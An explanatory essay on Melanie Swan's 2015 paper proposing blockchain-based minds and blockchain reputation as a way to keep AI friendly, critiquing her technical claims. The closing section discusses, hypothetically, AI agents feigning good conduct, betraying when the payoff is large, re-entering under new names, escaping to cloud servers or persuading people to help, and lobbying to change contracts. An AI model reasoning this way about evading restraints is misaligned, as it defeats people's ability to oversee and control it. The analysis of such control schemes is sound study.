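# Melanie Swan's "Blockchain Thinking: The Brain as a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation"

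## Swan's ideas about blockchains and minds before the paper, 2014 to early 2015

Melanie Swan's *Blockchain Thinking: The Brain as a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* is a speculative commentary about building minds on a blockchain, the type of shared record that underlies the digital currency Bitcoin. It appeared in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* in December 2015. Swan defines thinking very broadly, as input, processing and output, and proposes to run each stage as a blockchain process. Memories would become registered entries, many computers would share the processing, and the mind's goals would sit in programs that nobody can secretly rewrite. Her proposal covers both machines and people, whose minds she expects technology to extend and eventually to copy. She hopes the same blockchain processes could protect the copies and keep artificial intelligence (AI) friendly to humans.

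The decentralized autonomous corporation (DAC) in the paper's subtitle is, roughly, a business run by software instead of managers. The idea is easiest to understand by starting with an ordinary payment.

### From a payment to a company without managers

Suppose Ana owes Ben $20 and wants to pay in bitcoin. Thousands of computers each hold a copy of the blockchain, the full list of bitcoin payments, and Ben has his money once those computers agree to add Ana's payment to the list. If she paid through a bank instead, the bank would change two numbers in its own books, and Ana and Ben would both trust its records.

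Ana's software writes a message that identifies some coins she received earlier and assigns them to Ben. It signs the message with her private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the signature against a matching public key without learning the secret. In *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, Vitalik Buterin (2013), who had co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* and went on to co-found the Ethereum blockchain, calls this kind of data self-verifying. A prime number is another example, because anyone can check by calculation that it is prime. Buterin adds that a signature cannot prove time. If Ana signs another message sending the same coins to Carol, that signature is also valid, and nothing in either message shows which came first.

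Miners decide the order of payments. A miner gathers recent payments into a block, checks the signatures, checks that nobody has spent the same coins twice, and races other miners to solve a puzzle designed to require a lot of computation. The winner adds the block. In 2013 this happened roughly every ten minutes, and each winner received 25 new bitcoins. Each block also contains a hash of the previous block, a short code that changes if anything in that block changes. Erasing Ana's payment a year later would therefore break the link to every block added since, and the person erasing it would have to redo the work for all those blocks faster than honest miners could add new ones. The way the network reaches agreement is called its consensus mechanism. In Bitcoin the majority of computing power decides, and a miner who backs a different history loses the reward.

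The miners know nothing about the logo. They have agreed only that Ana had the coins, and that Ben's payment counts and Carol's does not.

A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms, lets Ana make the payment conditional. Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, defines it as a mechanism that takes in digital assets and redistributes them by a formula, using data that nobody has when the contract begins. His example is a $500 website, but the same steps apply to Ana's $20 logo. Ana pays the money into the contract, which locks it. When Ben finishes, he sends the contract a message, and if Ana agrees, the contract pays him. If Ben gives up, he can send a message relinquishing the money. If he says he has finished and Ana disagrees, a judge decides after seven days, because the program cannot judge the logo itself. Swan and others use the word oracle for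 a service that supplies a contract with facts from outside the blockchain, and much of her proposal depends on trustworthy oracles.

A program could take Ana's place. It would hold the bitcoin, commission the logo, pay Ben, sell the logo to a customer and use the proceeds to commission another. Buterin (2013) proposed something similar in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*. He argued that two centuries of automation had replaced manual workers but left management untouched, and asked whether one could automate management instead by writing a company's mission statement as code. The code would earn revenue, pay people for the jobs it could not do and find hardware to run on. Buterin regarded Bitcoin as a crude prototype, with coins as shares and miners as employees, though it had almost no information about the outside world except the time.

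Buterin did not coin the name, and he credited an earlier exploration by Daniel Larimer, a software developer. In *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, Stan Larimer (2018) dates Daniel Larimer's coinage to early September 2013, about two weeks before Buterin's first article. The Larimers had an interest in the credit, but Buterin's acknowledgement supports their account. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a scholarly history of the term, Hassan and De Filippi (2021) write that cryptocurrency enthusiasts had been using the phrase in forums and chats, and that it reached a wider public in 2013, in good part through Buterin. By 2014 he and others preferred "decentralized autonomous organization" (DAO), since much of what they wanted to build was not a business. Following Daniel Larimer, Buterin kept DAC for the kind that pays dividends to shareholders.

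Swan uses the term "DAC" more loosely than Buterin does. Her DAC posts its constitution openly on a blockchain, has to raise funds, and tries to earn revenue from services it can provide. Her description doesn't include shareholders or dividends, and it is hard to say who would hold shares in a brain. In Buterin's terminology, the subtitle should probably say DAO.

Swan puts the intelligence itself on the blockchain, which Buterin had advised against. He came close to her subject when he wrote that the capacity to think and the capacity to hold capital are in theory all an economic agent needs to survive in a market, but his corporation was to do little of the thinking itself. It would need to keep secrets, such as the key to its own wallet, from the computers running it. With the cryptography he proposed for this, the number of steps rises with the cube of the number of computers, so ten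 computers need about a thousand steps and a thousand need about a billion. He took a thousand computers to be near the practical limit. He therefore reserved the method for the core of the program and recommended outside contractors for high-level thinking. In May 2014 he summed up a DAO as automation at the centre with humans at the edges, and suggested that a true AI should probably run on private servers.

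Buterin also acknowledged that these systems were not fully autonomous. In March 2013, the newest Bitcoin software accepted a block that the previous version rejected, and the blockchain split in two. The operators of the big mining pools agreed in an online chat to move to the branch that the older software accepted, so that most users would not have to upgrade. Six hours later, that branch had overtaken the other. Buterin describes this as a deliberate majority override that the community considered legitimate. A blockchain's permanence therefore depends partly on its operators choosing not to change it, which matters more when it holds somebody's memories than when it holds a $20 payment.

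### Swan and her book

Swan came to the subject from finance, philosophy and do-it-yourself science. Her contributor biography on Edge, *Melanie Swan*, lists a business degree from Wharton, a master's in contemporary continental philosophy and several start-ups, including DIYgenomics and the Institute for Blockchain Studies. She taught at Singularity University and was an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with roots in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities beyond their present limits. IEET prefers the term "technoprogressive" and gives human enhancement a central place in its work. Much of what became the 2015 paper first appeared on the institute's website.

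Swan's *Blockchain: Blueprint for a New Economy*, published in January 2015, divides the field into currency, contracts, and a third stage covering everything else, from voting and health records to academic publishing. Bailey (2015), in *The Blockchain*, an admiring article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, mainly took from the book that the technology was much more than Bitcoin. The book already discusses minds in several places. It has a section on "Personal Thinking Blockchains" alongside others on digital art and notary services, the chapter on contracts ends by considering the blockchain as a path to AI, and the conclusion discusses friendly machines and using smart contracts to look after digital minds. The book also has a chapter on limitations, including the privacy of personal records, and a section conceding that the blockchain does not suit every situation. The later paper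 has no comparable chapter or section.

Swan wrote the first versions of her idea before the summer of 2015, when Ethereum went live and made general-purpose smart contracts practical for most developers. At the time she was writing, autonomous corporations, the concept she was extending to brains, existed mainly in blog posts.

### One argument in several drafts

The first of those versions was a blog post of November 2014, which IEET reprinted the same month. Swan imagined a future with many kinds of intelligence, all connected to networks and needing to transact on them, and suggested that a network could enforce good behaviour by refusing agents with bad reputations. She also described three levels of information, with raw data at the bottom, data that other people have recommended in the middle, and data that a blockchain's consensus has confirmed at the top, with what she called a crowd's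 vote behind its quality. Two months later she gave this idea its own article, *Blockchain Consensus Models Increase the Information Resolution of the Universe* (2015).

Unlike the payment example, the claim conflates proof that a message was recorded with proof that it is true. Bitcoin's miners can vouch for Ana's payment because the record contains everything relevant to it. They would also record a message from Ben saying that the logo is a masterpiece, but consensus would show only that the message was there by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. Buterin had made this distinction in 2013 with the example of the temperature in Berlin, which computation cannot confirm unless somebody reports it. He thought a network might get honest reports by paying the people whose answers match the majority's, but he also showed that such a scheme goes wrong when the voters gain from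 shifting the answer slightly. The distinction matters for a system meant to hold memories, because a memory can be mistaken even if nobody has altered it.

In January 2015 Swan made the case for friendly AI again, this time with Nam Huynh in Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site. She explained the outlook behind these ideas most fully in her answer to that year's question from Edge, an online salon that puts one question a year to a large group of scientists and writers. The 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think. In *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence*, Swan (2015) replied that it is more useful to ask how very different thinkers will live together than to ask "who thinks how". Her list of future thinkers includes unenhanced humans, humans with brain-computer interfaces or cognition-boosting drugs, simulations of the cortex,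 uploaded minds, corporations, neural networks and blockchain-based autonomous organisations.

She expected these minds to differ from one another. Machines did not evolve by competing for mates and status, or at least not in the same way, so their values may be fundamentally different from ours. She gave two examples of differences already emerging. People can choose whether to keep a contract, whereas code executes even if circumstances have changed since it was written. Human memory also fades, which leaves room for forgiveness and a fresh start, while a machine's record keeps every detail.

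The early texts and the December paper share the transhumanist premise that humans, enhanced humans, uploads and AIs will live in one society and will have to deal with each other, even though they may never understand each other. A blockchain appeals to Swan because a party to a transaction does not need "to know, trust, or understand the other entity, just the code".

That is right for some dealings. Ben can accept bitcoin from Ana without knowing whether she is a person, a company or a program, because he only needs the coins to arrive. It is harder when the bargain concerns something outside the record. To settle a quarrel over the logo, Ana and Ben need a judge who has some idea of what each of them meant by a good logo. Most of what minds would want from one another, such as care, honest advice or being left alone, seems more like the logo than the coins. Swan seems to have recognised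 some of this difficulty. She called blockchains "perhaps not a full answer" to the problem of friendly AI, and asked for a set of shared aims, above contracts and treaties, in which every kind of mind has an interest in growing and realising its potential. She also suggested dropping the division into friendly and unfriendly machines, though the December paper returns to it.

On 28 March 2015, Swan gave the idea its eventual title at the Texas Bitcoin Conference in Austin, where she proposed four "killer apps" for it. IEET published a summary in April. The first app was friendly AI, though Swan acknowledged objections to her argument. Two others were smart contracts that act as advocates for digital minds and services for assembling a mindfile, a digital record of a person. The fourth, "blockchain deep-learners", got less attention afterwards. Swan argued that machine learning had taken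 off once researchers had enough data, citing Google's system that learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos. Large collections of personal connectomes, maps of the connections in individual brains, might similarly reveal how brains represent thoughts, and that might inspire new kinds of AI. The blockchain would only control who may open which file, so this app requires the least of blockchain technology, and its most speculative part is the neuroscience.

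A conference manuscript accompanied the talk, and the magazine published the finished version in its December issue. The contents page of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2015) lists the piece under "Commentary" with the asterisk that marks refereed articles. Referees had therefore reviewed it as a commentary, and it contains no experiment or working system for them to check.

Near the start, Swan describes the article as a "highly-speculative" application of blockchain concepts which "does not consider the immediate feasibility, appropriateness, or impact of such implementation". The earlier manuscript has nearly the same sentence, with "risks" in place of "impact". "Risks" fits the text better, because Swan discusses many benefits: better memory, less biased judgement, and help for people recovering from strokes. Her only substantial discussion of risks is a passage about smart homes,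 in which hackers break in and a toaster with faulty ethics sells pictures to a gossip site. Given the disclaimer, Swan didn't need to show that anyone could have built a blockchain mind in 2015. But most of the paper's claims are about how such a mind would behave once built, which is a separate question.

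## The 2015 design for a mind that runs on a blockchain

In *Blockchain Thinking*, Swan defines thinking as input, processing and output. Inputs come from the senses or from memory. Outputs can be actions, payments, new memories or reminders to do something later. A utility function, which is a formula for the mind's goals, scores how well the outputs turn out. Swan notes that manufacturing and elections have the same structure, so she limits the definition to cases that involve thinking or understanding. That makes it circular, but this does little harm because she uses it mainly to list the parts a mind needs. A Blockchain Thinker, her name for a mind built this way, needs a place to store memories, a way to process them and goals.

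### Memories as separate files

Swan assumes that each memory is a discrete unit that a computer can encode, store and copy any number of times. She sets aside what a memory is and how brains store one. Where memories blend or overlap, she would still store them as separate units.

Suppose Ana, who paid Ben $20 for a logo, has become a Blockchain Thinker, and one of her memories is of Ben promising to make the logo blue. Swan's design has four levels of memory:

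1. The system registers the memory on a blockchain under a unique address, so that Ana can look it up and check it later. The file itself would presumably sit elsewhere, as Swan proposes for brain maps, with only a pointer and a record of ownership on the blockchain.
2. Many computers hold copies. Algorithms decide how many copies to keep and where, and swap memories in and out as Ana uses them more or less.
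3. The system keeps every past version, as the website GitHub does for computer code. If Ana later comes to remember Ben promising green, the blue version is still there with its date.
4. "Soft-hashing" covers ideas that Ana has not finished having.

Swan has everyday uses in mind, though a searchable diary would be enough for most of them. When Ana meets an acquaintance, she could have the name of the woman's partner and the woman's latest post ready. Software could also search Ana's memories for signs of biased judgement.

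To support the idea of separate, manageable memories, Swan cites *Neural Turing Machines*, a 2014 paper from Google DeepMind. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka connected a neural network to an external memory, a table of numbers that the network learns to read and write, and trained it on simple tasks such as copying and sorting. Swan writes that neural networks had not included memory before, but the Long Short-Term Memory network of 1997 did, and Graves and colleagues adapted it for their own design.

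The external memory has separate slots, but the network reads a weighted average of them. If three slots hold 10, 20 and 60, and the network gives them weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it reads 1 + 16 + 6 = 23, a number that no slot contains. Writes are also spread across slots, so one write can slightly change many of them. Graves and colleagues chose this design because they train the network through small adjustments, which an all-or-nothing choice of slot does not allow. In practice the network mostly concentrates on a few slots, but this type of memory is still a poor match for Swan's registry, which would need a new entry for every slot that a write changed.

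She also cites drugs that improve memory or weaken traumatic memories. These drugs show that doctors can alter memory, but not that memory comes in units.

### Where the blockchain comes in

Swan relies on IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, for the second and third levels. She calls it "blockchain-based functionality", but IPFS is not based on a blockchain. Benet (2014), in *IPFS*, combined a directory spread over many computers, file swapping in the style of BitTorrent, version tracking in the style of Git (the software behind GitHub), and names whose ownership can be verified from the names themselves. A file's address is its hash, so anyone who downloads the file can hash it and check that the result matches the address. Pairs of computers keep accounts of what they have sent each other, but the network has no shared ledger. Benet lists cryptocurrency blockchains among the things people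 could build on top of IPFS, which is the reverse of Swan's description.

The mistake matters because it hides how little of the memory system needs a blockchain. Copies, tamper checks and version histories all work without one. The blockchain mainly adds a date that everybody accepts. Ana can use IPFS alone to show that a file matches its address. But she needs a record that neither she nor Ben controls to show that the file already existed in March, before they fell out. *Content Addressed P2P File System for the Web with Blockchain-Based Meta-Data Integrity* (2019) describes a system that keeps files on IPFS and puts each file's hash, author, size and type on a separate blockchain. This design is close to Swan's first two levels.

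IPFS does not guarantee that a file will survive, either. Somebody has to "pin" it, which means telling a computer to keep its copy. If nobody pins Ana's memory, the blockchain may still hold the hash of a memory that no longer exists. According to IEEE's *InterPlanetary File System*, data on the network is also public by default, so Ana would have to encrypt her memories before storing them. To remove one, she would need the cooperation of every computer that had pinned it.

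### Checking a million memories

Swan suggests hashing a whole brain state with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many files into one. Suppose Ana has 1,048,576 (2^20) memories. The system hashes each memory into a 32-byte code, then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 codes. Each further round halves the number again, so after 20 rounds only one code is left, called the root. Ana puts the root on a blockchain.

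A year later, Ben wants to check that nobody has edited Ana's memory of the blue logo. Ana sends him the file and 20 hashes, one for each round. The first is the hash that the system paired with the memory's own hash, the second is the one it paired with the result, and so on up the tree. Ben hashes the file, joins the result to the first hash, hashes that, and repeats the step with each remaining hash. After 20 rounds he should have the root that Ana put on the blockchain. If somebody has changed a single letter of the memory, he will get a different root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, whereas a list of the hashes of all her memories would take up about 33.5 million.

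Swan also imagines using the Merkle tree to reload earlier brain states, but its 32-byte root contains no memories, so Ana would still need all the stored files. She proposes using Merkle trees to confirm that an upload has captured a person's thoughts, emotions and experiences as well. A hash can only compare files, so it cannot check a scan against Ana's living brain. If the scanner missed half her memories, the tree would still verify the half it recorded. Scanning her twice would not solve this, because any measurement noise would produce two different roots, and the roots would not show whether the scans differed by one stray reading or by all her childhood memories.

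### Ideas still in progress

The same sensitivity makes ordinary hashes useless for the fourth level. Suppose Ana has a vague idea for a logo with a bird on it, and an hour later she imagines the bird with a slightly longer tail. The hashes of the two versions would look unrelated, so an observer could tell that something had changed, but not that Ana was still working on the same idea.

Swan's answer, soft-hashing, draws on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who distinguished clock time from duration, which is time as a person experiences it and can seem slow or fast. She extends duration from time to the experience of having ideas. A soft hash would record how an idea feels as it develops, including the sense that an idea is missing, but she gives no method for computing one.

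At a minimum, similar ideas would have to get similar codes. The Neural Turing Machine already does something like this when it searches its memory. The network outputs a rough version of the content to be retrieved, and the system scores each slot by how closely it matches. But if a small change to an idea barely changes its code, a slight forgery is hard to detect. Ana would therefore need a similarity-based code for finding her ideas and an ordinary hash for protecting them from forgery.

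Bergson's philosophy also gives this design awkward support, because Swan begins by dividing memory into countable units. Bergson thought that duration is continuous and that dividing it in this way falsifies it.

### How human memory compares

Three years after Swan's paper, Cho, Cushing and colleagues (2018) looked for similarities between some components of blockchains and episodic memory, the memory of events a person has lived through. The group included psychologists and staff of the blockchain company Harmony. They say at the start of their paper, *Blockchain and human episodic memory*, that they do not think the brain implements a blockchain.

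One component is the linked list, in which each item holds the address of the next. People similarly often reach one memory through another, and few can say directly what they did on 21 October 1997. There is also evidence that the brain divides experience into events. When experimenters added phrases such as "a while later" to a story, people found it harder to recall information across the break, even though the story's content was the same. This gives some support to Swan's discrete units, at least for memories of events.

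Cho and colleagues compare hashing with pattern separation, in which the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, records similar things, such as an orange and a tangerine, in different groups of neurons. The separation is only partial, because memories formed close together in time share neurons, and some of the cells active when a person recalls a car may also be active when they recall a boat. Files on IPFS don't overlap in this way. If human memories depend on shared cells, it may be impossible to copy one of Ana's memories out of her brain as a self-contained file, or the copy may leave out part of what made the memory hers.

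In their closing section, Cho and colleagues write that such analogies help only if people also recognise where they fail, and that they should be judged by whether they lead to useful experiments. They propose several, including one in which researchers would give people a false memory of a real event and then test them on the original details. People should still do better than chance on those details if the brain only adds records, as a blockchain does, but not if it overwrites them. Cho and colleagues also concede that blockchains have no equivalent of false memories, and that other research has found memories disrupted beyond recovery.

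Swan proposes no experiments. In her defence, she is designing a new kind of mind, and an artificial memory need not resemble a human one. But the differences between them become a problem when she wants to move a human memory into the artificial mind.

### Processing

Swan hopes that a mind spread over many computers would be like a brain with extra processing nodes. She argues that supercomputers already exceed the brain in raw speed, and puts the brain at 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second and the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 at 10³⁴. In her view, supercomputers still do not think because they repeat one simple design many times, while the brain is varied and non-linear.

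The second figure is wrong. TOP500's *November 2014* (2014), the ranking she cites, lists Tianhe-2 at 33.86 petaflops, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Swan's number is roughly 300 quadrillion times too high, and all 500 computers on the list together reached only 3.1 × 10¹⁷. Perhaps somebody mistook the 34 in "34 petaflops" for an exponent. With the correct figure, Tianhe-2 is still faster than her highest estimate for the brain, but only about threefold. Her estimates for the brain span a factor of a thousand, so a threefold lead is weak evidence that speed was not the obstacle.

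A traditional blockchain is also an odd way to add processing power, because every computer checks every transaction. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that Swan mentions, instead gives each computer a different piece of a problem. Cho and colleagues put Bitcoin's limit at about seven transactions a second, with up to an hour to confirm one. At that rate, registering Ana's memories one by one would occupy the whole network for about 42 hours, although she could register their Merkle root in a single transaction. Developers have been working on "sharding", which divides the checking among groups of computers and is closer to the "packetized thinking" that Swan describes.

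### Who keeps the records

Bitcoin's miners use computing power to make cheating expensive. Swan thinks a mind could avoid most of this waste because its parts have less reason to steal from each other. In what she calls a self-mining ecology, the parts of one system record each other's transactions. Her main example is a smart home where the bathroom sensors record what the kitchen sensors do, and vice versa. Rotating the job would be better, because no group could predict which one would record it next. Each group has an incentive to be honest because it belongs to the same household, has a reputation to keep, and needs the others to record its own transactions. In a mind, the input, processing and output functions would record each other's transactions in the same way.

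This might catch one faulty sensor, but it is much weaker against a fault that the parts share. If the bathroom and kitchen sensors run the same software, a hacker who gets into one set can probably get into the other. Swan admits that the parts are not fully independent and suggests that neighbouring houses could record for each other. But a mind with three functions has no obvious neighbours, and if the majority decides, any two functions can overrule the third. Swan also wants the mind to earn and hold money, which would give hackers something to steal.

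Her other replacement for Bitcoin's puzzles is "proof of intelligence". In one version, participants need a reputation for being able to think before they can join. In the other, a miner has to produce a new idea or association before it can record a transaction and collect a reward in "Mindcoin" or "Ideacoin". The effort would then go into thought instead of pointless arithmetic. But Bitcoin's puzzles are very hard to solve and very easy to check, and each depends on the blocks before it, so a miner cannot save up old answers. Ana's bird logo might take longer to judge than it took her to think of, and she could have thought of it years earlier.

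Networks have since adopted the name "proof of intelligence." Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, lists Bittensor under proof of intelligence, and DeepBrain Chain, which rents out graphics chips for AI, under a mixture of proof of intelligence and delegated proof of stake. In proof of stake, participants deposit coins, and larger deposits bring more influence over the record. In the delegated form, coin holders can lend that influence to others. Bittensor is closer to Swan's idea. Its miners run AI models, validators score the models' answers, and better answers earn more of the network's token. Yet Mafrur describes the underlying consensus mechanism as a variant of delegated proof of stake. The network still relies on validators with coins behind them to decide which answers are good.

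Mafrur compares ten AI tokens and finds that nearly all the AI runs outside the blockchain, which handles payments and coordination. Users have to trust that a provider ran the model it promised, because checking an answer often means doing the work again, and validators may collude. Cortex, an exception, runs models on its blockchain but has attracted few users. Numerai's results are easier to check because it rewards financial predictions, which can eventually be compared with the market. Mafrur concludes that many projects copy centralised AI services and add a token, and that decentralised networks cannot match the big companies' clusters of graphics chips for training large models. Swan thought a lack of such massively parallel hardware was holding AI back.

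### Ideas as money, and the brain as a corporation

Swan also calls ideas the currency of thinking and suggests managing them through demurrage, a charge on holding money that encourages people to spend it. A program would periodically redistribute ideas, information or "potentiation" around the mind to stimulate new ideas. IEET's summary of her talk gives the full term as long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons.

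Ideas are a strange currency because a person who shares one still has it. An idea spreads through a mind by being copied, so no part of the mind has to give it up. Demurrage would make more sense for something scarce, such as processing time. If one part of the mind reserved time and left it idle, that time could go to another part with work to do.

This internal economy is most of Swan's support for her subtitle. She discusses the brain as a DAC directly only in a short passage in the section on mining, where she writes that a brain would need a public constitution, funds and revenue, like any other DAC. Each of its functions would need to support itself, possibly by recording transactions for the others. She does not explain who would write the constitution, who could amend it, or what would happen to a function that ran out of money.

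The last omission is serious for a mind. Ana's memory of where the fire exit is might earn nothing for thirty years. It would be among the first memories lost if each memory's earnings had to cover its storage, or if the system dropped copies that she rarely used. Swan's redistribution program could perhaps subsidise such memories, but she proposes it only as a way to produce more ideas.

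## The argument that blockchains could keep AI friendly, from 2014 to 2026

Swan's argument for friendly AI hardly changed between her blog post of November 2014 and the paper of December 2015. In both, she argues that an AI with goals will need to use networks to prove its identity, get access to resources, and buy and sell things. If those networks run on blockchains, a consensus mechanism must approve each step. If it approves only agents with a good reputation, nobody will process the transactions of an AI that cheats or harms people, so only friendly AIs will get anything done.

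Swan thinks it does no harm for a malicious AI to pretend to be good, because the AI has to keep behaving well to protect its reputation. In *Blockchain Thinking* she compares such an AI to sociopaths, who often lead productive lives in human society. This part of the argument is attractive because it relies on an AI's conduct, which is much easier to observe than its motives.

The paper adds three more reasons. Machines can read and run code, so an AI would understand the rules. The record is public and permanent, so anybody can see what the AI is doing. Nobody can change a smart contract once it runs, so the AI's behaviour will not change later. Swan still calls the reputation argument the most important of the four.

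### Who decides what counts as good behaviour

Bitcoin's miners approved Ana's payment to Ben because she had signed it and had the coins. They would have approved it even if Ben had stolen the logo. To refuse bad agents, a network needs somebody to define bad conduct, identify who is guilty of it and report the verdict to the blockchain. A contract can then act on the verdict automatically, but the AI's friendliness depends on the judges, and Swan does not say who they would be. In the mixed society she imagines, many of them could be AIs. An agent might mistreat people and still have an excellent reputation among trading programs that rate it on prompt payment and don't check how it treats people.

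The other three reasons have similar gaps. A machine that can read a rule can also look for ways around it. The public record shows what an AI has done on the blockchain, but not what it will do next. Today's AI models consist largely of billions of numbers set during training. Even if a company published all of them, nobody could reliably use them to predict how the model would act in a new situation. And even if a contract is fixed, the AI that uses it can go on learning, or the AI's owner can replace it.

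Reputation also restrains an agent only while it gains more from honesty than from betrayal. For example (the numbers are not Swan's), suppose an AI earns 1 for each round of honest dealing and values each later round at 0.9 times the one before. Its honest future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If it can betray somebody once for 50 and never trade again, it does better to betray. A more patient AI, with a discount of 0.99, would value honesty at 100, so it would turn down 50 but accept 101. Few people can gain more from one betrayal than from decades of ordinary life, but a very capable AI might, so Swan's comparison with sociopaths may not apply to it.

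The restraint is weaker still if the AI can return under a new name, and in Swan's 2014 version agents stay pseudonymous. Suppose other agents trust newcomers immediately. An AI that cheats in one round and returns under a new name in the next gets whatever it gained by cheating, plus 9 for an honest future that starts one round later. Staying honest is worth 10, so the AI now comes out ahead whenever cheating gains it more than 1. A network could require a deposit or a waiting period from newcomers, though this would also burden the honest ones.

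Swan's confidence in the argument varied. IEET's summary of her talk in April 2015 first says that only friendly players could transact, then mentions unspecified objections and says only that blockchains "could potentially encourage certain kinds of behavior". Swan was similarly cautious in her Edge essay, where she counted the rigidity of contracts partly as a drawback. She was bolder in the December paper, where she presented this rigidity as an advantage and suggested that blockchains might be the "perfect venue" for developing friendly AI.

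### Goals written as contracts

Swan also wants to put an AI's goals on the blockchain. Each Blockchain Thinker would try to maximize a utility function written into smart contracts as part of its constitution. Its designers would choose what the function rewards, such as economic sustainability, new ideas, learning, contribution and equanimity, and how to measure and combine them. They could also use the blockchain as a "sandbox" to test Thinkers with different goals and ethics.

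Swan's only worked formula is for a human. She offers 0.33 Sleep + 0.33 Work + 0.33 Play as a basic measure of a balanced day. If the three quantities are hours, every day scores 0.33 × 24 = 7.92, because the weights are equal and the hours always add up to 24. Somebody who works for all 24 hours scores the same as somebody who spends 8 hours on each activity. Multiplying the hours would reward balance. An even split would score 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, a day with 12 hours of work and 6 each of sleep and play would score 432, and 24 hours of work would score zero.

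Swan suggests that phones and wearable devices could set the coefficients from the time a person spends on each activity, but this makes the formula worse. If each coefficient is a share of the day, the balanced day scores 8, because each of the three activities contributes a third of 8 hours. A day spent only working scores 1 × 24 = 24. A sensible person would ignore this result, but a Blockchain Thinker has to maximise its function, and on Swan's account nobody could correct the contract once it was running. Swan meant the formula as a starting point. She wanted to add qualitative measures from complexity science, such as correlations and fractal patterns, but she does not say how to include them in the score.

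She also hopes to make intelligence follow a power law, which she takes to mean exponential growth at a "measurable and possibly controllable" rate. Power laws and exponentials are different. As x goes from 10 to 20, the power law x² rises from 100 to 400, while the exponential 2ˣ rises from 1,024 to 1,048,576. Anyone trying to control a growing AI would need to know which kind of growth it followed.

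### Whether an AI would stay on the network

Even a well-designed blockchain would restrain only an AI that needs it, and an AI would stop needing it once it could pay to run elsewhere. In an online forum discussion of a similar idea, one participant suggested that transaction fees would bankrupt a hostile AI or slow it down, and that a decentralised network would stop it from gathering too much power. Another answered that the AI could move from Ethereum to a rented cloud server, where the same code would run several orders of magnitude faster.

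The first participant replied that the copy could do little if everybody else did business on blockchains, like a brilliant computer with no internet connection. Others pointed out that such a computer could persuade somebody to connect it, and that ordinary servers are on the internet anyway. The reply therefore works only if an AI can get almost everything it might want only through a blockchain, and Swan's argument depends on the same assumption.

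An AI in that world could still find people willing to deal with it. Another participant noted that many people disapprove of how Jeff Bezos spends his money but still shop at Amazon. An AI that sold cheap medicine or good investment advice could gather resources through many small trades, whatever its reputation. The first participant replied that on a proof-of-stake network, where influence depends on deposited coins, the AI would need a majority of those coins to take control, and their owners might refuse to sell once they became suspicious. That might stop the AI from rewriting the record, but it could still become rich and powerful through trade.

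Existing cryptocurrencies make the problem harder. A bank requires identity documents to open an account, but a program can open a Bitcoin wallet by itself. A participant in a separate discussion concluded that a clever enough script could earn money and hire people without a bank, but doubted that this changed the danger much, since an AI able to threaten humanity could probably take over the banking system too. But Swan's network would have to turn agents away, which Bitcoin does not do.

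### The DAO and Buterin's answer

Swan's claim that nobody can change a running contract faced a major test six months after her paper appeared. The DAO, an investment fund with no managers, launched on Ethereum in April 2016. Investors used ether, Ethereum's currency, to buy tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. By late May the fund held more than $150 million in ether.

The fund's code was public, and programmers soon noticed a flaw. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. An attacker's program could respond to each payment by requesting another, and the contract would pay again because the balance had not yet changed. By 14 June programmers had proposed fixes, which were awaiting members' approval. On 17 June an attacker exploited this flaw along with others and moved 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million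 at the time and nearly a third of the fund.

Some people called the attack unethical but valid because the code allowed it, which is a reasonable view if code is law. But The DAO's rules also locked the ether in its new account for 28 days, which gave people time to debate what to do. On 20 July most of the Ethereum network switched to a new version of the blockchain, which moved the ether to an address where investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, which never reversed the attack.

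Ethereum's operators had overridden the record, as Bitcoin's had in 2013. People could use the same power to step in if a contract had given an AI a bad goal. But it also makes contracts less reliable for restraining an AI, because an AI with money or persuasive power could campaign for a change of its own. Public code helped programmers find the flaw, but it didn't protect the investors, because the attacker could read it too and acted before the members had approved a repair.

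On 4 July 2016, while the ether was still locked, Buterin argued that AI safety researchers and blockchain designers share a problem, since both are trying to control a complex, clever system with a simple one that is hard to change afterwards. An AI told to cure cancer might kill everybody who could get it. If its designers ruled out killing, it might freeze everybody instead. The DAO's programmers had likewise written code that did not match their intentions. Buterin admitted that the scale was different, with agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000 in AI safety, and agents with an IQ of more like 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150 in blockchain design.

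Whereas Swan valued contracts that keep running no matter what happens, Buterin praised rules that slow things down, because The DAO's long delays had made a rescue possible. He suggested that designers could prove mathematically that a program cannot take a certain action in less than seven days, or that trusted curators can vote to block an action for 48 hours. The curators would have enough power to stop an attack but too little to cause more than moderate disruption themselves. Buterin recommended such proofs only as partial protection, because he thought it impossible to prove in general that a program is honest.

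A delay also helps only if people notice the problem in time. Anybody watching the blockchain could see ether leaving The DAO, but an AI's harmful plan might look like ordinary business for much longer than a week.

### Registries of AI agents in 2026

By 2026, AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks for people, had begun to hire and pay each other. An agent dealing with strangers needs a way to tell which ones to trust. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) propose an Ethereum standard with three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number that links to a description of its services. The reputation registry handles feedback from clients. The validation registry records independent checks, for instance by a validator that puts down a deposit and runs the job again. De Rossi and his co-authors want security to increase with the stakes,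 so that diagnosing a patient requires more of it than ordering a pizza.

This system is milder than Swan's. The registries do not block transactions, payment runs separately, and each client decides how much weight to give an agent's record.

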